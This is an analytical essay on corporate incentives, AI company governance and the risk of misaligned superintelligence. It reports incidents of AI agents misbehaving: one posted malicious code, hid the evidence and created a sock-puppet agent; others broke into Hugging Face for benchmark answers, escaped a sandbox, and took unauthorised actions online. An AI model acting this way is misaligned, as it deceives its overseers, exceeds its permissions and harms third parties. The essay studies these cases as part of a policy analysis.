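# Corporate Incentives, Researcher Norms and the Risk of Misaligned Superintelligence

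## The claim and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of their leaders expect to build machines more intelligent than people, and have said that such machines could do enormous harm. Many people inside and outside these companies argue that the pursuit of profit makes that harm more likely, because the firms gain from moving fast while other people would suffer most of the harm from an accident. Some add that the firms need their researchers, who could change how the firms behave by refusing unsafe work. The argument combines economics, engineering and some guesswork about what motivates people, so its parts are easier to judge separately.

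### Terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *ASI existential risk* (2025), by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, uses nearly the same definition and gives the example of AlphaGo Master, a Google DeepMind program. It played the board game Go so well that Ke Jie, one of the greatest human players, called it a "God of Go", but it wasn't a superintelligence because it could only play Go. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in chemistry, law, persuasion and software all at once, and no such system exists yet.

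Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and also the research into how to do so. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it. Value alignment is its ability to hold to general principles and act reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An assistant that summarises the right file on request shows goal alignment. If it comes across a stranger's medical records while doing so and leaves them alone without being told to, that is closer to value alignment.

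An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an example at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that when a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has a general explanation for such behaviour. He warns that an AI may derive harmful subgoals from whatever goal people give it, even when no bad actor is involved (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

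Misalignment in this sense does not require consciousness. Hinton likes to say that the companies are creating "beings", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has replied that they are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That seems mistaken, because the agent on GitHub did the same thing to the maintainer whether or not it experienced anything.

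A frontier company is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A start-up that sells a legal search tool running on Astra is not a frontier company. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make models more able, rather than safer. Designing a larger training run is capability work, while testing whether the resulting model lies to its evaluators is safety work. The boundary is often blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique. But it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product and so, on Nielsen's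 account, helped to start the race that followed.

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke drifts over the next town. AI has already produced externalities. In 2026, a test run by OpenAI harmed another AI company, Hugging Face, when a swarm of the OpenAI agents being tested broke into it. The agents were trying to get the answers to a benchmark, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

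Finally, a social norm is a rule people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. A recent example concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the natural ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of the scientists who had been working towards them published a joint warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Acting together and in public made this a norm rather than a set of private scruples, because each scientist could see that the others had stopped, and anyone still tempted knew that colleagues would disapprove.

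### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI costs so much that only profit-seeking firms, or firms funded by profit-seekers, can build it.
2. Such firms gain from speed and bear only a small part of any catastrophe.
3. They therefore underfund the alignment work that a superintelligence would need.
4. They depend on researchers, who could withhold their labour.
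5. A shared norm among researchers could change what the firms do.

Many people accept the diagnosis in premises 1 to 3 but think the remedy in premises 4 and 5 is hopeless.

The "therefore" in premise 3 rests on the economics of externalities. Suppose that releasing a model six months early brings a firm a gain g and adds a probability p of catastrophe. Let h be the harm the catastrophe would do to the firm's own decision-makers, and H the harm it would do to everybody. The firm has a selfish reason to release early whenever g > p × h, although the expected harm to everybody is p × H. The decision-makers are a few dozen people among eight billion, so h is a minute fraction of H, and there is a wide range of cases in which early release benefits the firm but does more expected harm than the firm gains. Similarly, alignment work that lowers p by d is worth d × h to the firm and d × H to the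 world, so a selfish firm stops funding it far too early.

This calculation omits two things. Early release also brings benefits that the firm does not capture, such as new medicines, and these should be weighed against the harms. Executives may also care about strangers, in which case h understates what they would count as a loss. The inference to premise 3 is therefore a presumption about incentives, which only evidence about actual spending can confirm.

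### Who holds the view

Hinton is the best-known advocate of the diagnosis. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he told Rogelberg that for the owners of the companies "what's driving the research is short-term profits" (*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg, 2025). Researchers, by contrast, he said, work on problems that have caught their curiosity, such as how to make a computer recognise things in images, and do not start from the question of humanity's future.

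The remark about curiosity does not fit well with the rest of the argument. If researchers neglect the long run because the next problem is interesting, they would probably do the same on a government salary, so profit would not be the cause of that part of the risk. But curiosity is easier to redirect than a need for money, which slightly supports premise 5.

By mid-2026 Hinton had made the point about money more concrete. He told an audience in New York that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". Someone interested in the future of humanity might instead place many different bets on developing AI that cares about people, but in his view nobody was putting much effort into that, as Lichtenberg reports. The newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* also quotes him as saying that companies have a legal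 duty to try to maximise shareholders' profits and no comparable duty "to not wipe out human beings". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so this description is too simple in its case. But Hinton's complaint about Anthropic is mostly the practical one that it must raise money to compete, which makes its original purpose hard to keep.

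Others reach similar conclusions by different routes. Nielsen thinks the disagreement is mostly sincere and rejects the crude view that people who dismiss the danger are simply greedy. He suggests that capital influences what people believe, because far more money goes to companies that advance capabilities than to safety work that no market pays for, and people come to think that whatever is succeeding must be right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the commercial race to make it harder to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he looks to legislation for a remedy. Nick Couldry goes furthest, in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), where he treats profit-seeking itself as the thing that is out of control.

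### More likely than what?

The claim that profit makes a misaligned superintelligence more likely needs a baseline for comparison. The risk over, say, twenty years is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it is misaligned if they do. Profit could raise either factor. If, to use invented figures, competing firms have an 80% chance of building one and a 20% chance that it is misaligned if they do, the risk is 16%. A state project with a 40% chance of building one and a 40% chance that it is misaligned has the same 16% risk, even though any superintelligence it builds is twice as likely to be misaligned. Two people can agree on all four numbers and still disagree about whether profit is the problem, because one is thinking about the chance that a superintelligence is built and the other about the chance that it is misaligned.

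A state project would have no shareholders, but it would still face rivals. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton said in 2023 that stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely, partly because of competition between companies and between countries. Whether firms or states cut more corners in a race is an empirical question that the five premises do not settle.

Premise 1 is the difficulty with using a nonprofit as the baseline. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the Stratechery interviewer recalls that it realized it needed to scale, partnered with Microsoft and added a for-profit arm. If premise 1 is true, a nonprofit at today's frontier was never possible. The realistic alternative is a nonprofit that has smaller models and arrives later, which is a version of the third baseline, a slower industry.

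The third comparison is the cleanest, since the firms and their owners stay the same and only the pace changes. Even heads of AI firms have called for a slower pace. In September 2026, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei called on AI firms to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November Altman and Brockman wanted the companies to agree limits on how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. These calls for a joint slowdown are much what one would expect from premise 2, since a firm that slows alone gives up the gain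 from speed. However, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to.

### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 fails if somebody other than an investor can pay for frontier AI, and a rich state could. According to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Anthropic has committed about $1 trillion to infrastructure and has yet to turn a net profit. Sums that large do not show that only profit-seekers could pay them. The defensible version of the premise is that profit-seekers pay for frontier AI today, which is all the rest of the argument needs.

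The most common objection to premise 2 is that executives do not want to die either. Nielsen grants this, and it means that h is above zero. But the fear of death restrains an executive very little if he believes p is close to zero, and Nielsen thinks money acts by influencing that belief. A more serious objection concerns China. If a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first, hurrying is a safety measure, and a firm with no interest in profit would hurry too. Kennedy attributes this reasoning to Anthropic and reports that Hinton is unconvinced and would rather slow everything down.

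Premise 4 has support from Altman, an unlikely source. Asked in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* how he assigns work to one of his staff, he said he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". The premise is false if the firms can easily replace those who refuse. It may also stop being true, because OpenAI's first stated priority includes building an automated AI researcher, and a company that had one would need the consent of fewer people.

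Premise 5 fails if no norm forms, or if one forms and the work moves to firms and countries that ignore it. The mirror-life scientists are only a partly encouraging precedent, because curiosity drove their research and they had no stock options to gain by continuing.

Company executives mainly dispute premise 3. The simplest version of their reply is that more capable models also follow people's intentions better, so a firm that pursues capability also gets alignment. Brockman called Astra "our most aligned model yet". Pachocki judges it significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes progress on alignment as "very intertwined" with general AI progress. Altman told Axios (2026) that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, "but we also have better tools to help us with it". If this is right, and if customers will pay for the kind of alignment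 that matters, the profit motive leads firms to fund the alignment work that, according to premise 3, it leaves underfunded.

None of the three says that capability will be enough. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher likewise considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Hinton, quoted by Field, responds that a system whose answers people like is not the same as a system that pursues the goals they intended. The executives could be right about the models they sell, and premise 3 could still be true of a superintelligence.

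Nielsen objects to premise 3 from the opposite side. He calls technical alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to make their products more attractive, which he thinks brings superintelligence closer. In his view, companies undersupply the safety that no customer buys, such as stopping the spread of technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. If he is right, a company could double its alignment budget and leave the world in more danger.

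## How the cost of frontier AI puts pressure on safety promises

The defensible form of Premise 1 is that profit-seekers pay for frontier AI today. It does not explain how their money could make a company less careful. The usual explanation is that computing costs so much that a company must raise outside capital, investors gain claims on its decisions and returns, and the company then revises any promises that conflict with those claims. Outsiders could only guess at much of this until October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

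### From computing bills to investors' claims

In an updated filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed to about 47%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

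The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders become more valuable, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic profitable partly for this reason in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

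The pressure comes mainly from future payments rather than current losses. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total. The $895.4 billion equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. The payments are spread over a long period, but Anthropic can only meet them if it keeps growing.

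Anthropic also needs money from outside investors. Mowshowitz estimates that it had raised $141 billion before its share sale and still had $131 billion of that. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and all but about $2 billion of that went to the company, before fees. Together, the remaining cash and the sale proceeds cover less than a quarter of Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI had also filed confidential papers for a share sale by June, and Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the sale is now likely to come in 2027.

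Voting shareholders can influence a company's safety decisions by replacing its directors. Contracts can also influence these decisions. Some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, although its customers can cut their usage quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger the company's access to computing.

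An example with invented figures shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion a year, pays $60 billion for computing and $5 billion for everything else, and has $5 billion left over. It then holds back a model for safety reasons and loses a fifth of its revenue to a rival. If its computing costs fell in proportion, to $48 billion, it would still have $3 billion left over. If contracts fix them at $60 billion, it loses $9 billion. The delay now threatens the company's survival, even though no investor has told it to be careless. In the externality argument, fixed commitments increase g, the firm's gain from releasing early, but do not change p, the added probability of catastrophe.

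### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

One argument from within effective altruism, a movement whose members were early to worry about AI, holds that a company that cares about safety must act exactly like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders want, or lose its computing. According to this argument, the company has to stay at the frontier to study the most capable models and attract good researchers. That takes computing on a scale that only large technology corporations, and to a lesser extent big investors, can pay for. A listed corporation such as Microsoft owes duties to its own shareholders, so it cannot sensibly stake billions on a developer that might withhold a finished model out of altruism when it could back a less scrupulous developer or build models itself.

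The same reasoning implies that special corporate structures meant to protect a safety mission will fail. Executives can defend almost any profitable decision by arguing that it funds safety work. They and the major investors can often rewrite the structure. If they cannot, the investors can move their computing chips elsewhere and the researchers will follow, leaving the people responsible for the mission in charge of a company without chips or researchers.

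OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence for this last point. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back.

The argument is wrong, however, to infer that a company that needs capital must maximise profit. The company only has to offer investors a better prospect than their other options. If its prospects are much better, it can spend the surplus on safety or turn some customers away. Anthropic seems to be in this position. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), buyers paid more than the planned $70 to $78 a share for stock that gives them almost no say in the company,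 valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. If only profit-maximising companies could raise capital, those buyers would probably have refused to invest without more control.

Buyers may tolerate founders keeping control because they expect it to make more money for everyone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The buyers' tolerance could therefore end if the founders began to sacrifice a lot of profit.

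A weaker claim is still defensible. A frontier company can give up some profit, but it will find it very hard to give up whatever keeps it at the frontier. Unlike the strong claim, this one leads to the prediction that companies may keep promises that cost them some revenue but will drop those that would make them fall behind the frontier.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its mission

Anthropic discloses the conflict on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must also balance the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. The duty to balance these interests allows directors to give up profit for safety without breaking the law, but it does not specify how much. Under Delaware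 law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing in this duty, so members of the public who could be harmed by an accident cannot.

Later in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reports. It also tells investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this warning and a more unusual one, that because Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

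Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair description but weak evidence of neglect, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. It lists ways in which h, the harm to the firm's own side, could be large, and nobody has to file a comparable list for H, the harm to everybody.

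Mowshowitz reads the prospectus less charitably than Mills does. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. On his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work alone and wants any slowdown to be industry-wide. If he is right, the plan depends on the kind of work that a safety promise would most need to be able to stop.

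### OpenAI's profit cap and its removal

When OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, its first defence against investor pressure was to cap returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive. Investors could not dismiss directors or the chief executive. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

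OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The cap was high enough to leave the ordinary profit motive in place, and was aimed at one unusual case, in which OpenAI built something worth more than any company had ever been worth. The first investors would then already have reached their limit, so they would gain nothing more from taking a further risk. The cap therefore weakened the profit motive in the situation where a superintelligence was most likely.

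Investors disliked OpenAI's unusual structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank then led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, which could have shrunk to $20 billion without a conversion by the end of that year. These terms closely fit the pattern in which the need for capital leads companies to revise their promises, since they tied funding to a deadline for abandoning the promise built into OpenAI's structure.

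OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, who can remove the chief executive. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. Formally, investors gained financially but got no power over the board. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect, so if the Foundation's directors had used their power to remove the corporation's directors, they would mostly have been removing themselves.

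OpenAI originally planned, in December 2024, to end the nonprofit's control. It backed down the following May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. State officials thus preserved nonprofit control, which investors had the most reason to remove, but they did not insist on keeping the profit cap, and OpenAI removed it.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the real danger is the opposite of the one critics describe. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), they warn that guardians of a mission may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought its corporate owner. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion leaves this problem unsolved. The events of 2023 give their warning some support, since the board's attempt to restrain Altman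 ended with his return and the departure of most of the directors who had voted against him.

### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic relied on control of the board from the start. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees gained, in stages, the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic expected them to deal with extreme cases rather than ordinary commercial strategy, for example by making sure that executives had reason to check a model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market.

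AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If so, the trust can act only when stockholders allow it, and it offers little protection against them.

The share sale changed the answer. Anthropic now has five classes of share, and four of them matter here.

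| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly, with one share | Has 50.1% of general votes, and elects the remaining directors |
| A | The public, and the co-founders | Has at most 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

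The trust can therefore replace most of the board, and the board can replace Amodei as chief executive, but neither can take away the founders' special share. The founders cannot dismiss the trust's directors on their own, but Mowshowitz finds that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders can do none of this. Amazon and Google mainly hold a fifth class of shares with no ordinary votes.

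Two provisions could restore outsiders' influence. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, and it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power to choose directors has no end date, so the trust may matter most after the founders have gone. Mowshowitz doubts that it is well suited to that role because he sees it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current trustees are a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

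The trustees' power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, and act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. A trustee who thinks a training run is too dangerous has to persuade the other trustees and then directors, who have to persuade or replace the executives.

These arrangements protect Anthropic reasonably well from outside shareholders, but less well from the financial interests of the people inside. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge probably weakens the motive that Hinton describes, but it doesn't remove it, and a founder who plans to give the money away may want the shares to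 rise so that there is more to give. The voting rules also don't cover the computing contracts. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips as well as capital, and could make a long halt expensive without a vote.

### Two promises the companies withdrew

If the weaker claim about the frontier is right, a promise to stop training should be among the first safety promises that AI companies abandon. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did.

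In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to publish more about the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if its leaders think that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors were pressing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and make the world less safe.

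The reasoning is defensible, and a firm with no interest in profit could accept it. But the change defeats most of the promise's purpose. The old wording required a company in second place to stop if it could not control the risk. Now that company can continue, and so can the leader if it does not believe it is leading. Two companies that were level could each decide in good faith that the condition did not apply. Anthropic's stated reasons concern rivals and the lack of regulation, so investors may have had nothing to do with the change. Even so, the company dropped the promise that could have made it lose its competitive position.

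Google, by contrast, can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, it published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In February 2025 Google removed the list. Its new principles call for human oversight, due diligence and feedback, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". They could permit weapons that the old list ruled out.

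Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the decision in a blog post. They wrote that countries are competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The promise concerned misuse, so its removal is little evidence of whether Google would train a misaligned model. It does suggest that the need for outside capital does not explain every broken promise. Google was not short of cash, and a large new customer and a race between countries seem to have been enough to make it drop the promise.

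### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to halt, it kept another promise at the expense of its business with the government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. President Trump then announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems.

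Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports. The company warns investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

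Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that only profit-maximisers survive. The company could have signed, but it chose a public fight with the most powerful customer in the world. It then raised more money in a public share sale than any company before it. The refusal was arguably good business, since it won sympathy from researchers and the public, including staff at rival companies who signed letters supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic could not have counted on that sympathy in February.

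The refusal was affordable, though. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. The designation could have cost far more by deterring military contractors, but it did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so Anthropic's refusal gave a rival a customer but no lead in capability, which is the pattern the weaker claim predicts.

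### The training pauses of 2026

The training pauses are a more direct test, because they did slow frontier work. OpenAI's first came in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The pause became widely known on 18 August, when Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) and *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) both describe the pause as covering only some of the company's training.

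Anthropic's pause became public about two weeks later. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company temporarily halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet from what were supposed to be test environments. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. The pause came six months after the company dropped its general promise to halt.

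OpenAI paused a second time in September, after reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written news digest, dates the start to 20 September and reports that the company also stopped evaluating its most capable models and letting them use tools. The first pause must have ended, at least in part, within three months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month. OpenAI set no end date for the second pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again.

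No law required any of this, and Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". A company that cared only about profit might still have paused, since lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. When an agent attacks a named company and the press finds out, the developer bears much of the harm, so its own loss (h) is unusually close to the total harm (H). A developer has much less incentive to pause over a risk that nobody outside the company can see.

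The pauses may also have cost less than they seem. A company that stops a training run still has the chips, and it can use many of them to serve customers. Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing it would need, so it probably had a use for the spare capacity. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included most of the summer. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's and doesn't mention the pause. A halt that continued while a rival released a clearly better model would be far more expensive, and would test Anthropic's ability to make the minimum payments in its contracts.

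## How competition affects spending on safety

The externality argument implies that even a company without rivals would spend too little on safety. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends time and money on safety may let a rival finish first. Economists have modelled both effects, so we can ask how much of the danger comes from the pursuit of profit and how much from the race.

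### One firm with no rivals

Suppose a firm spends s billion dollars on safety, leaving a probability p(s) of a catastrophe in which the firm itself would lose L billion dollars. If it cares only about money, it chooses the s that minimises s + p(s)L. For illustration, let p(s) = 0.1e^(-0.1s). The risk is then 10% if the firm spends nothing, and each additional $10 billion cuts the remaining risk by about 63%.

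The firm stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. With this formula, it spends s = 10 ln(L/100), with L also in billions, and the remaining risk is 10/L. If L is $1 trillion, which is less than buyers valued Anthropic at in November, the firm spends about $23 billion and leaves a risk of 1%. If L were the full loss to society, say $100 trillion, the firm would spend about $69 billion and leave a risk of 0.01%.

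The additional $46 billion would cut society's expected loss from $1 trillion to $10 billion. But it would cut the firm's own expected loss by only $9.9 billion, so the firm doesn't spend it. A firm with less than $100 billion to lose spends nothing on safety.

Safety is cheap in this example, since spending only triples when L rises a hundredfold. If money had little effect on the risk, which may be closer to the truth, the main way to reduce it would be to wait, and the externality would lead companies to move too fast rather than spend too little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

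In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push L closer to the full loss. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people harmed will not be customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

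Market pressure to be safe is imperfect even in mature industries. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. The examples show that a firm can survive being caught cutting corners, but two selected cases cannot establish that doing so is profitable on average, and both companies paid heavily.

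### Adding rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much later work starts from this model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

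A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut this by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. A win is worth 0.5 more than a loss, so the extra chance of winning would raise the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI would be 0.01 more likely to fail, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel,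 so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

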